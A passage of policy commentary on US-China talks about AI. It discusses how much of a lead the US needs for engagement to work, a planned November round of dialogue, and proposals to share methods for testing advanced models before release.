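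The talks also bear on Anthropic's claim that engagement works best with a large lead. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump has "more leeway" to approve them because he is confident that America is ahead. That supports Anthropic's claim, but Trump was confident with a lead of months, well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

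UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed the next round of their AI dialogue for November 27. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. IFP wants Washington to go further and use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them. Sharing test methods would be a modest start, but it could help with the missing safety evaluations that Anthropic complains about, and neither country would need to be far ahead to do it.
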